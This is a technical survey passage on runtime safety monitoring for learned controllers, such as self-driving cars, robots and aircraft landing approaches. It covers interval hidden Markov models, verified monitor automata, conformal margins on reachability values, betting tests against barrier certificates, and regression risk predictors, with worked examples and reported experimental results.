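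Suilen and colleagues start with the interval $[0.0001, 0.9999]$ and strengths of 5 and 10. Suppose the simulator visits the ice 100 times and the car slides off 25 times. The frequencies fit such a wide interval, so $n = 10$, and the new bounds for sliding off are

$$L' = \frac{10 \times 0.0001 + 25}{110} \approx 0.227, \qquad U' = \frac{10 \times 0.9999 + 25}{110} \approx 0.318.$$

The new strengths are 105 and 110.

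Here the true value, 0.25, lies inside the interval, but the rule does not guarantee this. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), which uses the same rule, acknowledges that the learned model may not contain the true one, but reports that in earlier experiments the intervals were tighter and still sound. In the first update, the interval's width shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, while the random error of an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The calculated chance that the upper bound for sliding off falls below the true 0.25 is therefore about 4% with 100 visits and about 43% with 10,000.

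By then, with plenty of data, the rule may still understate some risks, but usually by little, since the typical error of the frequency is only about 0.004. The rule is more cautious where data are scarce, so the upper bound is also more reliable for rare transitions than for common ones. For a transition with a probability of at most 10% and an expected count of four or less, the upper bound after the first update cannot fall below the true probability, because even at the low strength the starting interval contributes the equivalent of about five observed cases.

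Suilen and colleagues also describe intervals with a real coverage guarantee, based on Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an observed frequency can stray from the true probability. For an error rate $\gamma$ and $N$ visits, the interval extends to either side of the estimated probability by

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}}.$$

With 100 visits and $\gamma = 0.01$, this margin is 0.16 on either side, which makes the interval more than three times as wide as the one above. The monitor is provably cautious only if all intervals in the model are correct at once. In a model with 3,878 transitions, splitting the 1% error rate equally among them widens the margin to 0.26. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would then take about 68,000 visits to every state. Splitting the error rate would give a firmer guarantee, but with less data than that the monitor might raise alarms almost everywhere.

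Skurka and colleagues prove instead that, as the number of samples goes to infinity, their intervals converge to the true probabilities and the monitor converges to the ideal one. The proof gives no guarantee for any finite number of samples. It also requires that the learned model have the same states as the true one and that the designers know in advance which transitions are possible, for example from the laws of motion.

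Probability intervals cannot compensate for a mistake in the model's structure. If the model has no state for a second maintenance vehicle, it cannot represent a collision with that vehicle, whatever the probabilities. More data will narrow the intervals without adding the missing state, so narrow intervals are not evidence that the model has the right states. Skurka and colleagues also test models that omit some of the system's variables, and they note that the convergence proofs do not hold for these models.

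### Sampling where the risk is uncertain

Ordinary simulation wastes much of its effort on common situations. The intervals for states that the system visits often soon become narrow, while those for rare states stay wide. Skurka and colleagues therefore direct the sampling with a refinement loop:

1. Sample a set of traces from the system.
2. For each trace, compute the lowest and the highest risk that the current interval HMM allows. The difference between them is the width of the trace's risk interval.
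3. Stop if the average width is below a chosen limit $\theta$.
4. Otherwise, take the traces whose width is above $\theta$, cut each one off at several points and use the model to sample a state that the system could be in at that point.
5. Run the simulator from these states, update the intervals with the new data and repeat, keeping the traces that were too uncertain and adding fresh ones.

In the car example with hand-picked intervals, the risk is between 0.05 and 0.15 after "dry, icy" and between 0.37 and 0.78 after "dry, icy, icy". These intervals have widths of 0.10 and 0.41, about 0.26 on average. With $\theta = 0.1$, the loop would continue, and further simulation would focus on "dry, icy, icy". The experiments used limits between 0.001 and 0.1.

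A second version of the loop chooses where to start the simulator based on the source of the monitor's uncertainty. It picks a random state that the system could be in at the end of the trace. If the risk from that state is uncertain, the simulator starts there. Otherwise, the uncertainty is mostly about how the system got there, so the simulator starts at the beginning. On average, this version did only marginally better.

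Refinement requires a simulator that can start in any chosen state, so recordings from a real runway are not enough. The stopping rule can also end refinement too early because it averages the widths of the risk intervals over the sampled traces. For example, 99 traces with a width of zero and one with a width of 0.9 would pass a limit of 0.01. A dangerous trace that never appears in the sample does not affect the average. A narrow risk interval shows only that the models in the set give similar risks, which can happen even if the true model is not among them.

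In the experiments, refinement consistently produced a final monitor closer to the ideal than learning from the same number of ordinary samples did, but the benefit varied. On a version of evadeV-6-3 with some variables removed, refinement produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states. On the smaller airport model, it made little difference.

### Interval models compared with point estimates

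Skurka and colleagues compared their monitor with designs that use no model, and also tested whether intervals improve on a plain HMM, which uses the observed frequencies directly as probabilities. They gave the plain HMMs the largest number of samples that refinement had used, repeated the learning ten times and compared the estimates with the true risk, which they could compute because each benchmark was a known HMM.

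One benchmark, evadeV-5-3, models two robots that may collide, where one robot observes the other's position. It has 1,001 states and 3,878 transitions. The monitor receives ten readings and must predict collisions over the next 20 steps. The plain HMM understated the risk on almost half of the traces, while the interval HMM overstated it on almost all of them. As a result, the plain HMM had a higher miss rate than the ideal monitor at many alarm thresholds, whereas the interval HMM did not have a higher miss rate at any threshold.

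The figure of almost one half is what one would expect from estimates that err upwards about as often as downwards. Most of the plain HMM's understatements were small. The other benchmarks gave a similar picture, with one exception, a model of the board game Snakes and Ladders with some variables removed. There the interval monitor also understated the risk substantially on some traces, though on fewer than the plain HMM. (On the largest models, every learned monitor was too far from the ideal one for firm conclusions.)

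These results support the claim that interval monitors are cautious in practice, even though the learning rule does not guarantee it. They do not by themselves show that intervals are worth the extra effort, since a designer could also reduce a plain HMM's misses by lowering its threshold. Intervals are better than a lower threshold only if they add more caution on the traces where the estimate is worse.

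Skurka and colleagues built another benchmark, unlikely-15, that tests this directly. Its 15 sections are increasingly hard to reach. A distinct trace leads into each one, and the learner needs several samples from a section to predict its risk. The plain HMM sometimes gave a low risk for traces whose true risk was high. The interval HMM had wide intervals there and overstated the risk instead.

Suppose that a rare state leads to a violation half the time, and that the simulator visits it only twice. With probability 1/4, both runs end safely, and the plain HMM then estimates the probability of a violation as 0. With the starting values of Suilen and colleagues, the observed frequency of safe endings, 1, lies above the starting interval's upper bound of 0.9999. Because of this conflict, the low strength of 5 applies, and the interval HMM's upper bound for a violation is $(5 \times 0.9999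 + 0)/(5 + 2) \approx 0.71$. Lowering the plain HMM's threshold would not correct its error here, because the threshold would have to be zero. The interval monitor overestimates the risk, but this causes few false alarms because the system rarely enters the state.

The researchers designed unlikely-15 to expose this weakness, so it shows how badly a plain HMM can fail but not how often it would fail on real systems. The interval models also benefited from targeted sampling, while the plain HMMs apparently learned from ordinary runs, so part of the difference in rare regions may come from the sampling. Training a plain HMM on the targeted samples would separate the effect of the sampling from that of the intervals.

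### Monitors that are verified in advance

All the monitors described so far calculate probabilities while the system is running. Van der Maas and Junges do this calculation at the design stage. Their monitor is a finite automaton, which changes state with each reading and raises an alarm in certain states. For the car, it only has to track whether the last two readings were both "icy". It doesn't need any readings from before the latest "dry", because that reading proves that the car was still on the road. The automaton needs very little computing power, and engineers can check it before use.

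The check determines whether the automaton is correct on all traces up to some maximum length. A suspected error on a single trace is easy to confirm by running the automaton on that trace and computing the risk with forward filtering. Ruling out errors on all traces is much harder. Van der Maas and Junges prove that the problem is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, which no known algorithm can do in polynomial time for every formula.

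The proof turns a logical formula into an HMM. Each relevant trace represents one way of setting the formula's variables to true or false, and its risk is the share of the formula's conditions that these settings satisfy. A trace with risk 1 therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The same construction shows that even approximating the highest risk of any trace is intractable in general.

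The verifier searches for a misclassified trace with a variant of unrolling. It picks an observation for each step, instead of following a given trace, and sends paths that contradict that observation back to the start. It must pick the same observation for all states at each step, since a trace contains only one observation per step. If no choice of observations produces a misclassified trace, the automaton is correct.

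The verifier also helps construct the automaton. The learning algorithm L* selects traces, and filtering determines whether each should trigger an alarm. Once L* has a candidate automaton that fits these results, the verifier either confirms it or returns a misclassified trace, which L* uses to improve the candidate.

To see whether the proof was worth the effort, van der Maas and Junges ran the same learning algorithm with random testing instead of verification, using up to 100,000 sampled traces per test. The resulting automata missed alarms in six of 38 benchmarks and raised no false alarms in any. Random tests easily overlook rare traces, since a trace with a probability of one in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 100,000 samples. The six failures do not measure how often these monitors would miss a hazard in operation, because a single misclassified trace, however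 rare, makes an automaton incorrect.

Verification can cover far more traces than testing. For a refuelling robot modelled with 132 states, the tool checked a 31-state automaton for missed alarms on about $10^{22}$ traces in six seconds. But the time this takes depends heavily on the model and the length of the traces. For an airport model with 128 states and traces of up to ten readings, ruling out missed alarms took about 21 minutes. On the icy-road benchmark, which has only three states, checking for false alarms took less than a second for traces of up to ten readings and about 21 minutes for traces of up to 25.

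Designers can make a monitor smaller and sometimes faster to learn by accepting either verdict for borderline traces. When van der Maas and Junges did this for risks between 0.1 and 0.35, the automata became two to five times smaller, and learning became much faster on some benchmarks. However, the monitor may then raise no alarm on a trace with a risk of up to 35%.

The proof applies to one HMM with exact probabilities, so the verified automaton is more sensitive to modelling errors than a cautious interval monitor. If the probability of sliding off a dry road were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the automaton would not raise an alarm after "dry, icy", although the risk had passed the threshold of 0.25. An interval monitor whose range included 0.3 would raise one.

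## Checking a reachability value or a safety certificate while the system runs

Control engineers often compute a function of the system's state in advance, so that the monitor only has to evaluate it at each step. A reachability value function measures whether the system can still avoid the unsafe states. A safety certificate is a function whose behaviour along the system's runs would prove the system safe. Both handle continuous quantities such as position and speed, for which an HMM needs a finite grid of states. But in their standard form both require the monitor to know the current state, and the aircraft on approach has only unreliable reports of the maintenance vehicle's position.

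### Reachability values

Let $h(x)$ be a safety margin that is zero or negative exactly in the failure states, such as the distance between a car and a wall. The reachability value of a state $x$ is the smallest margin along the run if the best possible policy takes over from there:

$$V(x) = \sup_\pi \inf_t h(x_t^\pi),$$

where $x_t^\pi$ is the state after $t$ steps under policy $\pi$. If $V(x) \leq 0$, no policy can prevent a failure. To compute the value, engineers solve the equation

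$$V(x) = \min\{h(x),\ \max_u V(f(x,u))\},$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows $x$ after command $u$.

For a car that approaches a wall at speed $v$ and can brake at a rate $a$, the value $V$ is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance $v^2/2a$. If $a = 8$ m/s² and the car is 50 metres from the wall, it needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so $V = 25$. At 30 metres per second it needs 56 metres, so $V \approx -6$ and a collision is certain.

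A monitor can use the value to filter the learned controller's commands. It predicts the state that the next command would lead to and switches to the safest policy if the value there is zero or less. If the value is exact and the system is deterministic, the monitor blocks every command that would make failure certain, and no others.

Real systems are subject to disturbances. Worst-case reachability takes the minimum over every disturbance $w$ that the engineers consider possible:

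$$V_{\text{worst}}(x) = \sup_\pi \inf_w \inf_t h(x_t^{\pi,w}).$$

This formula is conservative because it contains no probabilities. Suppose the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road but only at 2 on ice, and the monitor cannot tell the two apart. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop on a dry road and 100 metres on ice. The worst-case monitor raises its alarm 100 metres from the wall, even if only one road in 1,000 is icy. It misses no hazards as long as the real disturbances stay within the assumed range. On the landing approach, this monitor would trigger a go-around whenever the vehicle was close enough to enter the runway at the last moment.

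Computing the exact value also takes a lot of computation. With a grid of 100 points per variable, a system with four state variables needs 100 million grid points, and one with six needs a trillion. Engineers therefore train neural networks, usually by reinforcement learning, to approximate the value and the safest policy. The approximation is not proven correct, and if the network gives a positive value to a state from which failure is unavoidable, the monitor misses the hazard. The learned safe policy may also be worse than the best one, in which case even the exact $V$ would overstate what the fallback can achieve.

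### Adding a conformal margin to a learned value

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, measure how much a learned value $V_\theta$ overstates safety and subtract a margin:

1. Run the system with the uncorrected filter and pick one random state from each run.
2. From each of these states, simulate the learned safe policy and record the value $V_\theta^*$ that it actually achieves.
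3. Compute the overestimate, $\max(0, V_\theta - V_\theta^*)$.
4. Use conformal prediction to find a margin $\hat q$ that a new overestimate will exceed with probability at most $\alpha$.
5. In operation, switch to the safe policy whenever $V_\theta - \hat q \leq 0$ at the predicted next state.

If the margin in the car example came out at 3 metres, the filter would switch once the learned value fell to 3 instead of 0. If the new states are exchangeable with the calibration states, then at each step

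$$\Pr\big(V_\theta^*(x_{t+1}) \geq V_\theta(x_{t+1}) - \hat q\big) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee bounds the probability that the corrected value still overstates what the learned safe policy would achieve from one state. It does not bound the miss rate. If $\alpha$ is 5% and 10% of the visited states lie close to the point of no return, the corrected value could be too high in half of those states and correct everywhere else without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also applies to each step separately, not to the whole run.

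Discounting adds another gap, because the learned value gives less weight to margins further in the future. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the margin stays at 1 until the run fails with a margin of −1, the discounted value is still slightly positive seventy steps before the failure. So even a correct lower bound above zero on the discounted value does not prove that the safe policy will avoid the failure.

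Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the exchangeability assumption may not hold, because the margin makes the filter switch earlier and the system then visits different states from those in the calibration runs. In a second stage, they therefore run the finished filter from new starting states and record the smallest margin to failure, $h$, in each run. Conformal prediction then gives a guarantee for the whole run. For example, the probability that a new run comes closer to failure than all of 999 such runs is at most one in 1,000.

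The second guarantee is closer to what an operator needs, but it covers the filter and the learned controller together, so engineers would have to repeat the calibration after every controller update. This loses one of the advantages that Hobbs and colleagues claim for runtime monitoring.

The same paper proposes an ensemble of learned values, each with its own margin and safe policy. The filter lets the learned controller continue if at least one corrected value is positive. This makes sense if the policies have different strengths, since only one of them has to recover the system. But a single overestimate can also cause a missed hazard. With five values and $\alpha = 5\%$ for each, the probability that at least one corrected value is too high could be as much as 25%.

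### Barrier and supermartingale certificates

A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that bounds the probability of ever leaving the safe set $S$. It has to satisfy three conditions:

$$B(x) \geq 0 \text{ everywhere}, \qquad B(x) \geq 1 \text{ outside } S, \qquad \mathbb{E}[B(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x] \leq B(x) \text{ inside } S.$$

The third condition makes $B$ a supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value is never above its current value. Ville's inequality limits how high such a process can climb. If $M_0, M_1, \dots$ is a non-negative supermartingale with a fixed starting value, then for any $c > 0$

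$$\Pr(M_n \geq c \text{ for some } n) \leq \frac{M_0}{c}.$$

We can prove this by stopping the process when it first reaches $c$, or after $n$ steps if it hasn't reached $c$ by then. Stopping cannot raise the expected value above $M_0$. If $p_n$ is the probability that the process reaches $c$ within $n$ steps, the stopped value is at least $c$ with probability $p_n$ and at least 0 otherwise. So $c\,p_n \leq M_0$. This holds for every $n$, so the same bound applies to the probability of ever reaching $c$.

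A system that leaves the safe set reaches $B \geq 1$, so the probability of ever leaving is at most $B(x_0)$. As long as the certificate is valid, $B(x)$ is a cautious risk estimate in the sense used for HMMs.

The risk bound from a safety certificate can be very cautious. One benchmark in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* has a single state variable $x$, whose next value is $x(1 - x^2)$ multiplied by a random factor drawn uniformly between −1 and 2. The safe set is $-1 < x < 1$ and the certificate is $B(x) = x^2$. The random factor has a mean square of 1, so the expected next value of $B$ is $x^2(1-x^2)^2$, which is never above $x^2$ in the safe set. From $x_0 = 0.4$, the certificate guarantees that the risk of leaving the safe set is at most 16%. The true risk is zero, because the largest possible next value of $x$ from any safe state is about 0.77.

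Barrier certificates belong to a larger family, the supermartingale certificates. These are functions $f$ of the state that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t] - f(X_t) \leq l(X_t)$$

in a given region, where $l$ is the largest expected change allowed. With $l = 0$ this is the barrier condition, and with a negative $l$ it can prove that a system will reach a target. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, give the example of a robot that starts 10 units from its target. Each step takes it 0.01 units forward or, with probability 1/4, makes it slip back by the same distance. If $f$ is the distance to the target, it changes by −0.005 per step on average, which proves that the robot will eventually arrive.

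These proofs hold only if the inequality is true in every relevant state of the real system. A network trained on samples may satisfy it in most states and violate it in others. In one of the barrier benchmarks, a neural certificate has a value of at most 0.127 at one point, while the expected next value there is at least 0.132. This single violation invalidates the proof. A correct certificate can also fail after deployment if a worn actuator or an unexpected slope changes the system. Then $B$ may be low in a high-risk state, and a monitor that relies on it will miss the hazard.

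### Betting against the certificate

A single rise in the certificate's value proves little, since the inequality limits only the average change. Both 2026 papers therefore collect evidence over many steps by having the monitor bet against the certificate. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step it chooses a stake $\lambda_n$ between 0 and 1 from what it has observed so far. After the step it computes a score $W_n$, which is positive if the certificate's value changed by more than the allowed amount, and updates its wealth:

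$$M_{n+1} = M_n(1 + \lambda_n W_n).$$

Giacobbe and colleagues scale the scores so that they are never below −1, which keeps the wealth from becoming negative. If the certificate is valid, the expected score is at most zero, and since the stake is at least zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{n+1} \mid \text{observations so far}] = M_n\big(1 + \lambda_n\,\mathbb{E}[W_n \mid \text{observations so far}]\big) \leq M_n.$$

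The wealth is then a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. So a monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm against a valid certificate, however long it runs and however it sets its stakes. Repeating a conventional 5%-level test after every step would not guarantee this limit.

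For the robot, a forward step has a score of −1/4 and a slip has a score of 3/4. With a constant stake of 0.4, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.9:

| Step | Movement | Wealth |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | | 1.00 |
| 1 | Slip | 1.30 |
| 2 | Forward | 1.17 |
| 3 | Slip | 1.52 |
| 4 | Slip | 1.98 |
| 5 | Forward | 1.78 |

Three slips in five steps are far too few to trigger an alarm. At the normal slip probability of 1/4, the expected factor is $0.25 \times 1.3 + 0.75 \times 0.9 = 1$, so the bet is fair. If a slope raised the slip probability to 1/2, the wealth would typically grow by about 8% per step and reach 20 after about 38 steps.

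The stake does not affect the false-alarm limit, but it strongly affects detection. With the maximum stake of 1, the monitor would need only about 22 steps on the same slope. On a gentler slope with a slip probability of 31%, a stake of 0.4 would trigger an alarm after about 350 steps at the typical growth rate. A stake of 1 would usually reduce the monitor's betting balance on that slope, even though the certificate has failed.

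The monitors therefore set their stakes according to earlier scores. Giacobbe and colleagues compare weighting all stored scores equally, favouring recent ones and favouring those from nearby states. The monitors also keep part of their initial wealth in reserve and use it to open new accounts at regular intervals. Without this reserve, a monitor that had lost most of its wealth before a fault began would take much longer to reach 20.

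### How quickly the monitors detected invalid certificates

In one set of experiments, Giacobbe and colleagues simulated a heated building, a pair of water tanks and a mass that a feedback controller steers by accelerating it. Each run had faults from the start and could last up to 32,768 observations. The table gives the number of runs out of 50 with an alarm. Where at least half of the runs had one, it also gives the median delay in observations.

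| Fault | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, inflow bursts in 35% of steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, inflow bursts in 45% of steps | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Mass, 5% feedback loss | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Mass, 20% feedback loss | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

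In the building with an 8% heating loss, the certificate's inequality failed at about a quarter of the observations, but the average score over the run was negative. Only the rule that favoured nearby states could bet selectively in the region where the inequality failed. Across the 18 faulty settings with these three systems, that rule raised an alarm in 84% of runs, compared with 30% for equal weights and 28% for recent scores.

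With the mass, the inequality failed at every observation, but the violations were small and therefore hard to detect. The paper proves that a number of observations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for detection, where $\varepsilon$ is a lower bound on the expected score. The 5% feedback loss produced scores a quarter as large as the 20% loss did, so detecting it should take about 16 times as many observations. For the equal-weights monitor, that would be roughly 36,000, more than the runs allowed.

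These delays would be too long for many hazards. At 20 observations a second, the fastest detection in the building would take 37 seconds, and the slowest in the tanks would take 24 minutes. The method suits faults that persist or return, since a brief fault may end before the wealth has grown enough for detection.

Another set of experiments used 16 pairs of learned controllers and neural certificates, with 48 faulty settings. When the monitors tested only whether the certificate's value rose on average, the rule for nearby states raised an alarm in 43% of runs and the other two in about 11%. Giacobbe and colleagues caution that alarms in the fault-free versions of these settings cannot be assumed false. They had slowed the simulated dynamics to obtain longer runs, and nobody had verified that the certificates were valid for the slower systems, so an alarm without a fault could be correct.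 For the same reason, the 43% is not a proven detection rate. False alarms can be counted in the three simpler systems, because their certificates are known to be valid without a fault.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* tests shorter runs of 400 steps, with 1,000 starting states per system and 1,000 runs from each. It compares an adaptive monitor, which bets only when the barrier has recently been rising, with a direct one that raises an alarm when $B$ reaches 20 times its initial value. On two systems with valid certificates, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9% for the adaptive monitor and 4.8% for the direct one, both within the 5% limit.

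The paper also tests two invalid certificates: one for an oscillator that receives an extra input from step 100 onwards, and the neural certificate with the counterexample above. The adaptive monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of the oscillator's starting states and 79% of the other system's, compared with 18% and 24% for the direct monitor. The direct monitor depends heavily on where a run starts. If $B$ starts at 0.1, the monitor raises an alarm only when $B$ reaches 2, although a value of 1 already marks the unsafe set.

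Engineers can also vary the alarm threshold over a run of known length. In the paper's patient setting, the threshold starts at about 1,090 and falls to 20 by the last step. This keeps the limit on false alarms at 5% and suppresses alarms from brief early fluctuations, but it delays detection. In the impatient setting, the threshold starts at about 7 and rises to 20. This catches some failures sooner but raises the limit on false alarms to 13.6%.

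### Failed certificates and actual hazards

An alarm from these monitors is evidence that the certificate has failed, but not necessarily that a hazard is near. On the oscillator with the extra input, the adaptive monitor in its patient setting raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, and the system never left the safe set in any of them. Every alarm after the change correctly indicated that the certificate had failed, but an operator who expected a hazard would have counted all of them as false.

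A hazard can also occur without an alarm. A valid certificate with $B(x_0) = 0.16$ allows up to 16% of runs to end in a violation, and none of these violations is grounds for an alarm. Even when the certificate is invalid, the system may fail before the monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm. In the system with the neural certificate, 43% of runs left the safe set. Stopping each run at the alarm reduced this to 23%, so more than half of the violations still happened.

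The most realistic test in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* used a simulated robot arm whose learned controller follows camera images and written instructions. The researchers trained one barrier per task on 20 fault-free runs, then introduced faults by rotating the controller's commands or pushing the arm with a constant force. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When an alarm locked the arm's brakes, this number fell to 19. Some of the remaining exits came within 35 to 39 steps, too fast for the monitor.

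At least 54 of the 97 faulty runs that stayed inside the workspace also had an alarm, so as a predictor of exits the monitor had a false-alarm rate of at least 56% on faulty runs. The unnecessary stops did little harm here, because only 12 of the 180 runs would have completed their task without them, and 10 still did with them. None of the 30 fault-free runs had an alarm. But these results are for the impatient setting with a nominal limit of 10%, for which the guaranteed limit on false alarms is 27%. A constant threshold restores the 10% limit, but with it 40 of the faulty runs left the workspace despite the stops.

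## Training a risk predictor from data

To build a regression monitor, engineers record many runs of the system, note which ones ended in a violation and fit a function that predicts the outcome from the observations. They need neither a transition model nor a certificate. This approach suits controllers that steer from camera images, because an HMM would require the probability of every possible image in every state, which nobody can write down.

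### Labelling the recorded runs

1. Run the system many times without intervening, and record the observations and any violations.
2. Take traces from these runs. Label a trace 1 if a violation follows within the horizon and 0 otherwise.
3. Fit a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, so that its outputs come close to the labels on average.
4. In operation, apply the function to the current trace, read the output as the risk and raise an alarm if it is above the threshold.

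Engineers should assign each run entirely to either the training data or the test data. Neighbouring steps of a run are nearly identical, so splitting a run between the two makes a monitor look better than it is.

The training labels determine what a risk predictor's score means. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots that follow camera images and written instructions, labels each run as a whole as a success or a failure, so its score estimates whether the run will eventually fail. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) labels a failed run as failing only from its "failure onset", roughly when the robot drops the object for the last time or falls behind the pace of successful runs, and leaves the earlier frames of failed runs out of the training data. Its score therefore indicates whether a failure is already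 under way and does not estimate the risk beforehand.

Labels can also come from a verification tool. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, train networks to imitate such a tool because the tool is too slow to use during operation. When the tool cannot determine whether a state is safe, they label the state unsafe, so the network learns some false alarms. Designers must also choose which states to label. A uniform sample covers rare states well, while a sample of the states the system actually visits makes the network more accurate where the system will spend most of its time.

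### Robustness as a finer label

An outcome label does not record how close a run came to a violation. Signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for measured quantities such as distance and speed, provides a number that does, the robustness $\rho$. For a simple condition $g(x) > 0$, the robustness at time $t$ is $g(x_t)$. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "always" takes the smallest value over the time window. If $\rho$ is positive, the run satisfies the specification, and if it is negative, the run violates it. For the minimum separation in the landing example,

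$$\rho = \min_{0 \le k \le h} \big(\text{distance}_{t+k} - d_{\min}\big).$$

Suppose $d_{\min}$ is 100 metres and the closest distances in three approaches are 400, 105 and 90 metres. The robustness values are 300, 5 and −10. The first two approaches have the same outcome label, "safe", but their robustness values show that the second was a near miss. This information is valuable when violations are rare.

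But a regressor fitted to robustness with squared error predicts the average margin, which is not the risk. If a trace leads to a robustness of 80 in eight runs out of ten and −20 in the other two, the average is 60, although the risk is 20%. Quantile regression avoids this by penalising errors in the two directions differently. For a prediction $m$ and a chosen $q$ between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$L_q(\rho, m) = \begin{cases} q\,(\rho - m) & \text{if } \rho \geq m,\\ (1-q)\,(m - \rho) & \text{if } \rho < m.\end{cases}$$

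With $q = 0.1$, the loss penalizes overstating the margin nine times as heavily as understating it by the same amount, and the best prediction is the margin that only the worst 10% of runs fall below. In the example this is −20, so a monitor that raises an alarm at negative predictions would catch the hazard. Apart from ties, it would raise an alarm whenever the risk is above 10%. Choosing $q$ therefore sets the alarm threshold before training, and a smaller $q$ means fewer misses but more false alarms.

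### The best possible fit is the ideal monitor

A monitor trained on outcomes of 0 or 1 can still learn the true risk, because the expected squared error (the Brier score) is smallest when the monitor's output equals $R(\tau)$, the ideal monitor's output. If $n$ training runs produce the same trace and $k$ of them end in a violation, the best output for that trace is $m = k/n$, which approaches $R(\tau)$ as $n$ grows. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is $-k\ln m - (n-k)\ln(1-m)$ here and is also smallest at $m = k/n$. A regression monitor's errors therefore come from its inputs, its model class, the optimisation or too few hazards in the training data.

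The choice of inputs matters because a predictor gives the same output for all traces that provide it with the same inputs. In the icy-road example, suppose engineers train a predictor on the second and third readings of each run, giving it only the latest reading each time. The car is off the road in 27% of the cases with an "icy" reading, so the best output for that reading is 0.27, whether the true risk is 10% (after "dry, icy") or 59% (after "dry, icy, icy"). With a threshold of 0.25, the monitor raises an alarm after both traces; with a threshold of 0.3, it raises no alarm after either.

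A model class can be too simple even when the inputs contain everything. Suppose that two reports, a few seconds apart, give the side of the runway on which the maintenance vehicle is, with 0 for left and 1 for right. An approach is hazardous exactly when the reports differ, because the vehicle is then crossing. All four combinations are equally common:

| First report | Second report | True risk | Linear fit |
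|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A linear model outputs $a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$. Half of the approaches with $x_1 = 0$ are hazardous, as are half of those with $x_1 = 1$, and the same holds for $x_2$. Neither report is informative alone, so the best fit has $b_1 = b_2 = 0$ and $a = 0.5$. This monitor raises an alarm on every approach if the threshold is 0.4 and misses every hazard if it is 0.6. More data would not help, but adding the product of the reports as a third input would, because $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ equals the true risk in all four cases. The regression baseline in the comparison by Skurka and colleagues is also a linear model, so more flexible regressors may not make the same errors.

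With flexible models, training may not find the best fit. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024) also tried networks that predict the time until the next violation, which would have covered every horizon at once, but these networks failed to train.

Finally, when hazards are rare, a regressor can estimate the risk as zero, as the plain HMM can. For a trace with a true risk of 1%, there is a 13% chance that 200 training runs contain no violation.

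### Reweighting rare hazards

When hazards are rare, a classifier can reach high accuracy by always answering "safe". Engineers often counter this by giving hazardous cases more weight in the loss or by repeating them in the training data. With a weight $w$ on each hazardous case, the best output for a trace changes from $R$ to

$$m_w = \frac{wR}{wR + 1 - R}.$$

In the earlier table of 1,000 approaches, 117 were hazardous and 883 were safe, so balancing the two groups means giving each hazardous approach a weight of $883/117 \approx 7.5$. The best outputs then rise from 0.01 to 0.07 for "staying clear", from 0.20 to 0.65 for "mixed" and from 0.70 to 0.95 for "crossing". With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor now also raises an alarm on "mixed", so it misses fewer hazards but raises more false alarms. A threshold of 0.12 on the unweighted outputs would produce the same alarms.

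For a perfect fit, then, reweighting only moves the threshold, and the output is no longer a correct probability. Reweighting can do more for an imperfect model, since it gives hazardous cases more influence on the fit, but it cannot add structure that the model lacks. With a weight of 4, the linear model in the two-report example outputs 0.8 everywhere, so at a threshold of 0.6 it switches from missing every hazard to raising an alarm on every approach. Repeating a hazardous run also adds no information about other ways the system can fail.

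An asymmetric loss also applies a weight $w$, chosen by how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With an output threshold of 0.5, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the risk exceeds $1/(1+w)$. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm above a risk of 5%.

Balancing the test data is a separate decision. It does not change the expected miss rate or false-alarm rate, because the first is calculated only from hazardous cases and the second only from safe ones. It does change the share of alarms that are correct, which can look far better than it would at an airport where hazards are rare.

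### Calibrating the probabilities

A predictor is calibrated if about 20% of the cases to which it assigns a 20% risk are hazardous, and likewise for other risk levels. Neural networks are often miscalibrated, so engineers use held-out data to adjust their outputs, for example by dividing the raw scores by a constant (temperature scaling) or by fitting a step function that never decreases (isotonic regression). The held-out data need to have the same base rate of hazards as real operation.

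These two adjustments never reverse the order of two cases, so if a hazardous case scores lower than a safe one, calibration cannot make the monitor catch the hazard without also raising a false alarm on the safe case. At a fixed threshold, however, correcting overstated risks removes false alarms and adds misses, and correcting understated risks does the opposite.

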